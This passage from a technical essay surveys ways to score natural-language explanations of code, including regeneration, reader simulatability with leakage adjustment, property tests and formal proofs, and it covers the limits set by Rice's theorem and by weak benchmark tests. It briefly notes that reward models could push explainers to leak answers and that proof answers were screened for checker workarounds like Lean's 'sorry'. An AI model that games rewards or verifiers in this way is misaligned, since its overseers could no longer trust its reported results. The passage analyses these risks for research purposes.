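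Rebuilding the program several times from each explanation reduces the noise but takes proportionally more computing. A trainer can also treat code that doesn't run as a missing result instead of a zero, and first confirm that the regenerator can rebuild each program from an explanation known to be good. Hiding only a few lines at a time, as Allamanis and colleagues do, gives the regenerator fewer chances to make mistakes, but the surrounding code then reveals more about the hidden lines.

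A stronger regenerator makes fewer mistakes, but it is probably also better at guessing the right program from a bad explanation. Scoring an explanation by the best of several attempts has the same drawback, because a false explanation passes if the regenerator happens to correct it once. Averaging over all attempts is safer, but it doesn't help if the regenerator makes the same correction every time.

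## Does the explanation let a reader predict the output?

A regenerator has to turn an explanation into a whole program. A reader has an easier job if it only has to predict what the program returns for a particular input. Researchers call an explanation's ability to support such predictions simulatability. To measure it, a trainer gives a reader, usually a language model, the explanation and an input but not the code, and compares the prediction with the program's real output. The same reader also predicts without the explanation. The score is the improvement:

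$$G(E) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i)$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the reader gets the output for input $i$ right with the explanation and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the same for the reader without it.

Researchers developed this measure for explanations of AI models, where the reader predicts the model's answers. Programs are easier to test this way because a trainer can compute the true output for any input on which the program finishes, usually with very little computation. Predictions also test faithfulness more directly for programs, because a program's description is supposed to say how it behaves, whereas an explanation of a model is supposed to be true to its internal reasoning.

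### Predicting `top_scores`

These are the likely predictions for `xs` = [5, 9, 2]. Every reader knows the function's name and parameters:

| k | Real output | Name only | With E1 | With E2 | With E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [] | [] | [] | [] | [] |
| 1 | [9] | [9] | [9] | [9] | [9] |
| 2 | [9, 5] | [9, 5] | [9, 5] | [9, 5] | [9, 5] |
| 3 | [] | [9, 5, 2] | [9, 5, 2] | [] | Can't tell |
| 4 | [] | [9, 5, 2] | [9, 5, 2] | [] | Can't tell |
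| Correct | | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

E1 has a gain of zero because it contains only what the reader could already guess from the name. E2 has a gain of 0.4. With E4, the reader answers three questions correctly and leaves two unanswered.

This separates a misstatement from an omission, which the round trip couldn't do because the regenerator had to write something for every `k`. But the reader has to be allowed to decline to answer. Otherwise it will probably guess the usual behaviour for `k` = 3 and 4, and E4 will get the same score as E1.

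### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also help a reader by simply stating the output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They studied models that answer commonsense questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another, and that explain each answer in a sentence. To detect a leak, they hide the question and check whether the reader can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if it can and 0 if it can't, and let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of leaking and non-leaking explanations. Then

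$$\text{LAS}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,\ell_i=0}(a_i-b_i), \qquad \text{LAS}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,\ell_i=1}(a_i-b_i)$$

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1)$$

The two groups count equally, however many explanations each contains. Otherwise explanations that leak the answer would dominate the score, because even human-written ones leaked it about 85% of the time on the commonsense questions and 97% on the sentence pairs. By this measure, human explanations improved the reader's predictions by 14.7 and 4.3 percentage points, respectively.

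The adjustment still gives credit for leaks, however. Suppose an explainer writes a separate note for each run of `top_scores`. For `k` = 0, 1 and 2 the note is "Returns the k highest scores, highest first", and for `k` = 3 and 4 it is "Returns an empty list." The last two notes leak, and they account for the whole gain. The plain average gain is 0.4, while the adjusted score, LAS, is higher at (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

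Human ratings don't solve this problem. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of explanations from online workers and found that they had little relation to leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer. A reward model trained on such ratings could therefore lead an explainer to reveal the answer in its explanations.

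Hase and colleagues also trained explainers to raise the reader's accuracy, with a penalty for leakage. In the reinforcement learning version, the reward for explanation $e$ of answer $y$ to question $x$ was

$$r = \alpha\, p(y \mid x, e) - (1-\alpha)\, p(y \mid e)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reader gives to the model's answer, and $\alpha$ balances usefulness against leakage. The training was unstable, and one explainer's LAS on the commonsense questions fell from −1.3 to −9.2. (A negative score means that the explanations mislead the reader.) A second method, which adjusted the explainer by approximate gradients instead, cut leakage from 86% to 75% in one case, but only one of its four changes in LAS was statistically significant. The models were small by current standards, so these results show mainly that the objective can be hard to optimize.

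### Letting the reader decline to answer

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) test an explanation on questions other than the one it was written for. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The reader predicts an answer only if the explanation implies one, and otherwise marks the question as unsimulatable.

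Let $C^*$ be the set of inputs for which the explanation implies an answer, $h_E(x)$ the reader's prediction and $P(x)$ the real output. Chen and colleagues define

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x \in C^*}\mathbf{1}[h_E(x) = P(x)]$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{\substack{x,x' \in C^*\\ x \neq x'}} s(x,x')$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and $s$ measures how similar two inputs are. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct. Generality is high if the explanation settles very different inputs.

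For `top_scores`, a simple choice of similarity is $s = 1 - |k-k'|/4$, which is 0 for the two most distant values of `k`:

| Explanation | Inputs answered | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 5 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| E2 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E3 | 0 of 5 | Undefined | Undefined |
| E4 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 0.33 |

Generality measures the variety of inputs for which an explanation gives the output, not their number. An explanation that gave the output only for `k` = 0 and `k` = 4 would have a generality of 1, twice that of E2. For a program, the share of inputs for which the explanation gives the output is probably a more useful measure.

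A trainer could combine the two ideas by giving one point for a correct prediction, none for "can't tell" and minus one for an error. The scores would be 5 for E2, 3 for E4, 1 for E1 and 0 for E3. The false E1 would beat the vague E3 because most of the five inputs are ordinary. If the penalty for an error were two points, E1 would fall to −1.

Chen and colleagues applied their measures to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the explanations had a precision of about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. As a check, they made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This suggests that the human readers in this experiment relied on the explanations.

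Precision barely correlated (0.01) with how plausible people found an explanation, so training on human approval may not make explanations more predictive. Chen and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning on the simulatability score itself, with a language model as the reader. GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as two people agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.49 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though agreement was only moderate in both cases.

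Some of that disagreement came from deciding what an explanation implies. Chen and colleagues let readers fill gaps with common knowledge, such as that pigs are omnivores. This rule would be harmful for code, because common knowledge about functions with names like `top_scores` would lead a reader of E4 to answer [9, 5, 2] for `k` = 3. The reader needs an instruction to decline to answer unless the explanation determines the output, and the trainer needs to check that the reader follows it.

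### Readers who already know the task

There is good reason to doubt that a model reader will rely on the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an earlier set of experiments called ConSim. Four open models served as readers and had to predict the output of a text classifier on six datasets. A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative or biographies by profession.

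Some readers saw only the task description and the names of the categories. Others also saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, explanations, or both. The explanations listed important words, gave written justifications, or described "concepts" that the researchers had extracted from the classifier's internal activity. Each reader then predicted the classifier's output for new texts without further explanations. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them.

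Readers who saw only the category names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A reader that always gave the correct category would score about 0.5. These readers must therefore have repeated at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about it, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

Explanations added little. For three of the four readers, the concept explanations generally raised the score by one to three percentage points, and written justifications did not reliably improve it. The fourth reader, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation. Predictions made with and without explanations agreed 77% to 90% of the time.

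On film reviews, the readers mostly gave their own judgment of the review. With only the category names, their predictions matched the correct answer more than 90% of the time but the classifier's output only 45% to 53% of the time. Instructing a reader to reproduce the classifier's output even when the reader disagreed with it generally lowered the scores.

The quality of the explanation made little difference. One method explained how the classifier recognised dentists by listing words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence in favour, while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against. Both methods scored 0.712 on the group of professions that included dentists. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where readers could not easily solve the task themselves.

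Poché and colleagues conclude that the readers relied mainly on prior knowledge, but they do not claim that the readers ignored the explanations. The explanations may also have contained little useful information. The readers were models with at most 15 billion parameters that did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of an explanation.

ConSim tries to block this shortcut by hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_1", but Poché and colleagues show that this creates another. They added a dummy explanation that only names the category, so that "Class_0" comes with the concept "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. When the names were visible, it scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation, so hiding them rewarded explanations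 for revealing what the labels stood for.

They recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test and always comparing explanations with a dummy explanation that leaks the labels. They also advise using several readers, repeating the test enough times to get stable results, and choosing tasks that a reader can't solve from prior knowledge.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had reached a similarly discouraging result with an earlier benchmark, *ALMANACS*. They asked GPT-4 to predict how two small models would answer yes-or-no questions about unusual scenarios. Averaged over all twelve topics, none of the four explanation methods led to better predictions than no explanation. GPT-4 did predict better when they gave it explanations known to be true, so it could use a good explanation.

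They avoided questions with objectively correct answers because a lesson on calculus, for example, would help a reader predict the answers of a model that is good at calculus, even though the lesson contains nothing about the model. The same problem arises with code. E1 describes what functions like `top_scores` usually do, so it helps a reader predict the output for every input on which this function behaves as usual.

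### Choosing inputs and readers for code

For a program, the counterpart of a classifier's error is an input on which the program doesn't do what its name suggests. Functions that models write from the name and parameters alone can serve as mutants, and they can also help find such inputs. A trainer runs them alongside the original and keeps the inputs on which the outputs differ. For `top_scores`, this would pick out `k` = 3 and `k` = 4. Most ordinary functions do what their names suggest, so these inputs may be scarce unless someone deliberately writes programs with misleading names.

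The test should still include ordinary inputs. The false explanation "Always returns an empty list" would get full marks if the test used only `k` = 3 and 4. With `k` = 1, 2, 3 and 4, that explanation, E1 and the name alone each get two of four, while E2 gets all four.

The choice of inputs affects training more than subtracting the baseline does. Like the forward lift, the baseline cancels out in group-relative training, so it only helps a trainer choose programs.

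Hiding the function's name has the same drawback as hiding the category names. Suppose the trainer renames `top_scores` to `f`, and a reader without an explanation gets none of the five outputs right. The false explanation E1 would then have a gain of 0.6. The sentence "This function used to be called `top_scores`" would have the same gain. That sentence is the natural leakage baseline for code, and an explanation should have to beat it.

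An explainer could also list answers, such as the output of `top_scores` for [5, 9, 2] and each `k` from 0 to 4. If those were the test inputs, the explanation would score five out of five. The leak check that Hase and colleagues use would miss this, because a reader who can't see the input doesn't know which answer to choose. It is safer to draw the test inputs after the explainer has finished and to use different lists. With `xs` = [4, 7, 1, 8] and `k` = 3, the real output is [8, 7, 4]. A reader who had only the old answers might predict an empty list, because that was the output for [5, 9, 2] with `k` = 3.

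ALMANACS takes a similar precaution. Its test questions contain phrases that never appeared in the examples, and the reader gets no explanation of the test question itself. Copied code is a problem here too, since a model reader could work through it line by line and ignore the English.

The reader also needs a test. Given E2, it should predict an empty list for `k` = 3. Given the false explanation "Returns the k lowest scores, lowest first", it should predict [2] for `k` = 1. If it still predicts [9], it is relying on the name, and its predictions can't be used to score explanations.

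### Tests on explanations of code

There is little direct evidence from code. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, come closest to the test described here. They took functions from real Python projects and had a language model predict each function's output for a given input from its signature (its name and parameters) and documentation.

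The tool Documentary writes documentation in repeated rounds. In each round, a model compares the function rebuilt from the description with the original, then revises the description to cover any differences. When documentation written this way passed as equivalent to the code, the reader's accuracy was 12.8% to 24.5% higher than with documentation written by people or by another automatic method.

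This gain is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much correcting errors helps the reader, because Documentary also adds missing details, which could help too. The model that compares the two functions is also told to ignore implicit errors and exceptions, so the writer has no reason to mention, for example, that `top_scores` fails on a list that mixes numbers with text.

In *SONAR*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) ran a related experiment with 2,152 model-written summaries of short Python functions. Three models each received a function's signature and a summary, and wrote ten assertions to test the function. Writing such an assertion usually means choosing an input and predicting the output.

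The assertions succeeded more often when the summary was good enough for another model to rebuild the function from it (a correlation of 0.41). Five measures of similarity to a reference text correlated less with the assertions' success (0.09 to 0.20). Summaries that left out implementation details tended to produce worse assertions (a correlation of −0.21), which suggests that readers need some of those details to predict outputs.

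But each model chose its own inputs, so someone who believed E1 could write ten correct assertions about `top_scores` by always asking for fewer scores than the list contains. The functions also came from HumanEval and MBPP, two well-known benchmarks, so many of them may have been in the models' training data. Dristi and Dwyer report no comparison with assertions written from the signature alone, so their results don't show how much the summaries contributed.

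Neither experiment rewarded an explainer for a reader's predictions, or picked inputs because the program did something its name wouldn't suggest.

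## What can no test establish about a program?

Traces, compiled tests, mutants, round trips and readers' predictions all depend on which inputs somebody picks. `top_scores` accepts lists of any length, so no finite set of runs covers them all. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can do, also rules out a checker that could read any program and any claim about it and always work out whether the claim is true.

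### Rice's theorem

The argument starts from the halting problem: no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. The result goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Suppose someone had written a function `halts` that always answered correctly. Anyone could then write this:

```python
def g():
    if halts(g):
        while True:
            pass
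```

If `halts` answers that `g` finishes, `g` loops forever. If it answers that `g` doesn't finish, `g` stops at once. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` can't exist.

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to behaviour in general. Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial claim about behaviour, meaning one that is true of some programs and false of others. For any such claim, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the claim is true.

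The proof shows that a checker for the claim would also solve the halting problem. Take the last part of E2, that the function returns an empty list when `k` is at least the number of scores, and suppose that a checker always decides correctly whether this is true of a program. To find out whether some program `a` finishes on input `i`, write:

```python
def t(xs, k):
    a(i)
    return top_scores(xs, k)
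```

We assume that `a` raises no errors and has no side effects, so it can affect `t` only by failing to finish. If `a` finishes, `t` returns whatever `top_scores` returns, and the claim is true of `t`. If `a` runs forever, `t` never returns, and the claim is false. By checking the claim about `t`, the checker would therefore determine whether `a` finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program.

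The same construction works for other claims. Some claims, such as "never returns more than `k` scores", are true of a program that never returns. For these, replacing `top_scores` in the last line with a program that violates the claim reverses the two verdicts.

The theorem applies even to a single fixed claim, such as the one about empty lists. It also applies to model judges, since a language model running on a computer is an algorithm, so training cannot produce a judge that is right about every program. The theorem rules out a perfect comparison for the round trip for the same reason it rules out a perfect detector of equivalent mutants.

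### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving a claim about a particular program. For `top_scores`, the claim about empty lists has a two-step proof. Sorting doesn't change a list's length, so `k >= len(ys)` holds exactly when `k` is at least the number of scores. In that case the function returns `[]`. This proof covers infinitely many inputs. Automatic tools have also proved that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish.

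A checker can also return "don't know". Every "true" or "false" it returns can then be correct, and the theorem implies only that it will leave some programs undecided. The theorem doesn't cover claims about a program's text, such as that it contains one call to `sorted`, and a parser can check those.

If the number of inputs is limited and every run finishes, a checker can try them all. For lists of up to three whole-number scores from 0 to 10, and `k` from 0 to 4, `top_scores` has 7,320 possible inputs, which a laptop can try almost instantly. For lists of ten scores from 0 to 100, there are about 1.1 × 10²⁰ lists for each `k`. Trying them all for one `k` would take about 3.5 million years at a million runs per second.

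A real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to it. A program with no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and then loop forever. But a million bits of memory have 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so waiting for the program to stop or repeat a state isn't a practical test.

### Sorting claims by what a run can settle

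As with traces, one run can prove that something is possible or disprove that it always happens. Claims about finishing are harder:

| Claim | Can runs confirm it? | Can runs refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list for [5, 9, 2] and `k` = 3 | Yes | Yes, if the run finishes |
| Sometimes returns an empty list for a non-empty input | Yes | No |
| Always returns at most `k` scores | No | Yes |
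| Never finishes on a particular input | No | Yes |
| Always finishes, whatever the input | No | No |
| Runs forever on some input | No | No |

A "no" in the table applies to programs with too many inputs to try them all. A single run that finishes disproves "never finishes", but waiting can't confirm it, because a program stopped after an hour might have finished in the next minute. For the same reason, running a program can't disprove "always finishes", and confirming it would take a run on every input.

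A famous example is a function that halves a number *n* if it is even, replaces it with 3*n* + 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Mathematicians have tried an enormous range of starting numbers, and the process reached 1 every time, but those runs don't establish that it always does.

Most sentences in an explanation are claims about every input, even if they don't contain the word "always". "Returns the k highest scores" is one example. A checker therefore has to recognise sentences that don't make such a claim, such as "may return an empty list", before it looks for a counterexample.

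### How much passing tests prove

If a claim fails on a share $p$ of inputs, then $n$ independent random tests all miss the error with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each independent test has a $p$ = 1% chance of revealing an error, 100 tests miss it about 37% of the time and 300 tests about 5%. With $p$ = 0.1%, 300 tests miss it 74% of the time. One hundred tests is realistic because it is the default in Hypothesis, a widely used Python testing library (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*).

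The share depends on how the tester draws the inputs. The altered E2, which has "at most" instead of "less than", implies that, apart from `k` = 0, the list is empty only when `k` exceeds the number of scores. It is therefore wrong only when `k` equals that number. Suppose a tester draws lists of 1 to 50 scores and values of `k` from 0 to 99, all equally likely. For any list length, exactly one of the 100 values of `k` exposes the error. E1 is wrong on about three-quarters of the same tests, so the first few would almost certainly refute it. If the tester drew `k` from 0 to 999,999 instead, 100 tests would almost never expose the error in the altered E2.

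Developers often measure tests by branch coverage, the share of the program's branches that the tests run. In the five-line version of `top_scores`, `k` = 2 leads to line 5 and `k` = 4 leads to line 4, so testing [5, 9, 2] with both values gives full branch coverage. The altered E2 is false but passes both tests, correctly predicting [9, 5] for the first and an empty list for the second.

An experiment from 2023 shows the same weakness on a larger scale. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to the HumanEval benchmark. They also selected small subsets of the added tests by different criteria. The table shows how many problems GPT-4 appeared to solve with each set:

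| Tests | Average number per problem | Solved by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Subset with the same branch coverage as the full set | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Subset that kills the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Subset that meets both criteria and catches the same wrong answers from other models | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full set | 764.1 | 76.2% |

The full set of tests exposed wrong solutions to 12.2% of the problems. The subset chosen for branch coverage exposed only a fifth of those, and the subset chosen using mutants exposed a little under half. The best way to choose tests was to use real wrong answers from other models.

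### Weak tests in code benchmarks

Liu, Xia and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions (11%). One date-validation function rejected December 31, 1999, because it was missing a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the error. Even the extended tests can't settle whether a program is correct. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) excluded two problems because their reference solutions failed their own tests. It also doesn't equate passing with correctness, because a problem's description often doesn't specify everything the hidden tests require.

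Later audits looked at SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix reported problems in real projects. A fix, or patch, counts as correct if it passes the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches could pass all the developers' tests and still be wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) generated more tests and identified 36 tasks whose original tests were inadequate. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 passing patches in one version of the benchmark (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in another (15.7%). These rates don't apply to the rest of the benchmark, because they come only from tasks with weak tests.

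Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, checked 11,041 passing patches from the thirty leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had screened for quality. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code had to convert a password to text before sending it to another program. Twenty-five patches omitted the conversion but still passed because the original tests used only passwords that were already text.

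Coverage was again a poor guide to how well tests catch wrong patches. The first tests that Yu and colleagues generated caught wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests aimed at unexecuted lines raised this only to 198, while tests aimed at plausible but wrong patches raised it to 251.

Tests can also check the wrong part of a program. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a change to the function `escape()` in Django, a web framework, that also required a change to another function, `urlize()`. The tests checked only the output of `escape()`, so a patch that left out the change to `urlize()` passed. Checking an explanation of how a function affects the rest of a program therefore requires tests of those other parts.

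Programming contests have larger test suites, but wrong programs pass those too. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote new tests for 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder without seeing the official tests or the submissions. One agent's tests exposed errors in 589 of 20,375 accepted submissions (2.9%), and five agents' tests together exposed errors in 906 (4.4%). On submissions that the official tests had rejected, the agents' tests caught almost as many errors as the official ones, while the same number of random inputs fell 10.9 percentage points short.

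Added tests can themselves be wrong. Xie and colleagues dropped 1,094 submissions from their count because they failed only on inputs that broke the problem's rules. An explanation can also fail on an invalid input. For [5, 9, 2] and `k` = −1, `top_scores` returns [9, 5], which E2 doesn't describe sensibly. But `k` was supposed to be non-negative, so this isn't a fair counterexample.

Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict, and corrected them by hand. In 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. Weak tests were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to OpenAI's agent-based review. Other faults included vague instructions and tests for details nobody had asked for.

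The same tradeoff appears when tests supply a training reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) points out that extra tests never let more wrong solutions pass, but they can make correct ones fail. Of 257 problems with generated tests, fewer wrong solutions passed than before on 120, but some solutions previously verified as correct began to fail on 134. A few of those failures exposed errors in the old labels, but others came from tests that took too long or changed the problem.

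### What stronger tools add and cost

In property-based testing, a person or a model writes a general property and a generator of inputs, and a library such as Hypothesis searches for a counterexample. In the notation of Naziri and colleagues, the test samples inputs to check

$$\forall x \in X:\ \text{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

where $\text{pre}(x)$ means that the input is valid and $P$ is the property that should hold for the input and the program's output. This suits explanations well because most of their claims have this form. When a test fails, the library also reduces the input to a simpler one. For the altered E2, that might be a list with one score and `k` = 1.

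The work is in writing a good generator and a strong enough property. Naziri and colleagues note that Hypothesis normally draws each input value separately, so a condition that links two values usually needs a custom generator. The boundary in `top_scores` is such a condition. A generator could draw the list first and then set `k` to one less than its length, its length, or one more. A third of the tests would then land on the boundary, and the chance of all ten tests missing it would be less than 2%. A weak property, such as the sorting contract that an empty list satisfies, can miss bugs even with the best inputs.

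Models can write these tests, but as with CASCADE, many of the failures are false alarms. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an agent tested 100 Python packages, and manual review found that 56% of its bug reports were valid.

Fuzzing tries far more inputs, often by altering earlier ones and keeping those that reach new code, but it usually checks mainly for crashes. Naziri and colleagues compared an agent that writes property-based tests with specialised fuzzers over 12 hours. On two compilers and the database PostgreSQL, the agent's tests reached 73% to 85% as many branches as the best fuzzer. But most of the bugs the agent found were wrong results, which a test can detect only by checking a stated property. A fuzzer could trigger the failure of `top_scores` on a list that mixes numbers with text, but it could show that E1 is false only if someone gave it E1 as a property to check.

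Bounded model checking, which Viverra uses, would refute the altered E2 with lists of length one. Raising its limit on loop iterations extends the guarantee to longer lists, but can make the check far too slow.

Deductive verification can prove that a claim about a program holds for all inputs. Someone writes the claim as a formal contract and adds the intermediate facts the proof needs, such as what stays true on each pass through a loop. A verification tool then checks the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, explain that the method remains rare because it takes much more human labour than programming. Language models are reducing that labour. In the benchmark, models given a formal specification wrote a program and a valid proof for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean.

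In that experiment, the model could choose a program that was easy to verify, but an explainer has to describe the program it is given. DafnyBench is closer to the explainer's task because it asks models to restore missing proof hints in existing programs. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate on it rose from 68% to 96% in a year, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* clarifies that 96% is the share of programs that at least one model solved. The best single model solved about 89%. These programs were also known to be provable, whereas an explainer's claims may be false.

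A proof is only as informative as the claim it proves. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications that trivial programs could satisfy. They also had to screen answers for ways around the proof checker, such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. To verify a Python function, someone would first have to translate it into a language the verifier supports, and a mistake in the translation could make the proof irrelevant to the original function.

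### Rewarding claims that nobody has refuted

A reward should keep "refuted", "proved" and "not refuted" separate. One counterexample is enough to reject an "always" claim, once the checker has confirmed that the input is within the claim's scope and that the test matches the sentence. A proof should receive full credit for the inputs it covers. If a verifier runs out of time, the claim is still only "not refuted", because a true claim can be hard to prove.

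The credit for an unrefuted claim should depend on how likely the tests were to expose it if it were false. Suppose half of all claims are false, and each false claim fails on 1% of random tests. A false claim then has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so a claim that passes them all is true with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A claim that passes 300 is true with probability 95%. But if false claims fail on only 0.1% of tests, 100 passes raise the probability from 50% to 52%, so the number of tests alone is a poor basis for a reward.

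A trainer can measure how strong the tests are by planting small errors in explanations known to be true, as in the altered E2, and counting how many the tests miss. If they miss 30% and half of all claims are false, an unrefuted claim is true about 77% of the time, provided that the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the explainer's own. The trainer could then give an unrefuted claim 77% of the full reward and add the remaining 23% for a proof. A much larger bonus would push the explainer toward claims that are easy to prove, such as that `top_scores` returns a list.

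But partial credit can't distinguish two explanations that pass the same tests. With tests only at `k` = 2 and `k` = 4, E2 and its altered copy get the same reward, so the reward can't steer training toward the true one until someone adds a test at `k` = 3 or proves the claim.

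## When is leaving something out unfaithful?

E4 makes one claim, that `top_scores` returns the k highest scores, highest first, when `k` is less than the number of scores. This claim is true and has a short proof, so it would pass any test. But most people who read only E4 would infer from it that the function returns [9, 5, 2] for `k` = 3, which is E1's false claim.

Every useful explanation leaves things out, usually without harm. E2 doesn't mention which sorting algorithm Python uses, but a reader who never thinks about the algorithm has no false belief about it. Leaving out a detail without implying anything false is called abstraction. An omission becomes a misleading silence when the reader fills in the missing detail incorrectly.

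### Why readers fill the gap

The philosopher Paul Grice described how people understand more than a sentence literally means. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperative and gives as much information as the conversation needs. Someone who hears "I read some of the report" concludes that the speaker didn't read all of it. Grice called this a conversational implicature. The speaker can add "in fact, all of it" without contradiction, so the implicature isn't part of the sentence's literal meaning.

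A reader of E4 likewise infers that nothing odd happens for larger `k`, assuming the writer would have mentioned it. Adding the four words "otherwise an empty list" prevents this inference.

The opening condition in E4 gives a careful reader a reason to ask what happens otherwise. Without it, the sentence would be "Returns the k highest scores, highest first", which is false for `k` = 3. Leaving out a condition can therefore make a true claim false. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents update the user documentation of open-source projects, gives a real example. One agent wrote that Helm 4, a tool for installing software, uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default for installations and upgrades. That default applies to new installations, but software first installed with Helm 3 keeps the old method unless the user switches. The agent explained this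 further down the page, but *DoGBench* still counted the opening as an inaccuracy.

A writer can also be vague without misleading anyone. Consider a fifth explanation:

- **E5:** Returns the k highest scores, highest first, or in some cases an empty list.

E5 is one word shorter than E4 and also true. Readers can't tell from E5 when the list is empty, but they know not to count on [9, 5, 2]. However, they can no longer be sure of the output for `k` = 1 or 2. E4 and E5 get the same mutant-exclusion score, since both rule out only the mutant without `reverse=True`.

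To tell them apart, a trainer could ask a reader, for each input, whether the explanation determines the output and what output they expect. A silence is misleading when the explanation doesn't determine the output and the reader confidently expects the wrong one. E4 probably has two misleading silences, at `k` = 3 and `k` = 4, and E5 has none if the reader takes the warning seriously.

Whether an omission misleads readers depends on what the program does as well as on the wording. E2 doesn't mention the caller's list, so most readers will correctly assume that the function doesn't change it. If the function sorted the list in place, the same sentence would mislead them.

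### Covering everything the code does

The strictest standard is that an explanation should cover all of the program's behaviour. Some published scoring methods come close to this. A judge prompt in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) takes points off any summary that omits any information in the source code. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) has a model rate summaries of COBOL, an old business language, from 1 to 5 for their coverage of branches, file operations and other significant logic. A low rating reduces the method's overall confidence in the summary. A 4 means minor omissions, such as edge cases. E4 might well get a 4, even though the edge case it omits is the only surprising thing about the function.

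Counting names is easier but worse. *Remember Your Trace* (2026), which presents a system for documenting whole repositories, averages the share of expected sections that are present and the share of names from the code that appear in the text. On the second measure, "`top_scores` uses `xs`, `k` and `ys`" gets a perfect score because it contains the function's name and all three variables, while E2 scores lower because it contains only `k`.

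A standard of full coverage favours a paraphrase of each line, such as this one:

- **E6:** Makes a sorted copy of xs, highest first, called ys. If k is at least the length of ys, returns an empty list. Otherwise returns the first k entries of ys.

E6 is true and nearly complete, but someone who can read Python would learn the same thing faster from the code. In *NaturalEdit* (2025), a study of editing code through its description, raters found that neighbouring parts of very detailed summaries often matched nearly the same lines of code. Detail can also hinder people who can't read the code. Liu and colleagues point out that implementation details users can't act on make the relevant guidance harder to find.

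There is also no clear point at which a description covers everything. E6, for example, leaves out the error for a list that mixes numbers with text, the time the sort takes and the memory the copy uses.

### Answering the reader's question

A more practical standard is whether the explanation contains what a particular reader needs. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (2026) scores a repository's documentation by how well a model can use it to answer questions about what the software does and where. Without documentation, the models' balanced accuracy averaged 48.68%, about the same as guessing, so these questions avoid a problem with many prediction tests, where readers already know the answers.

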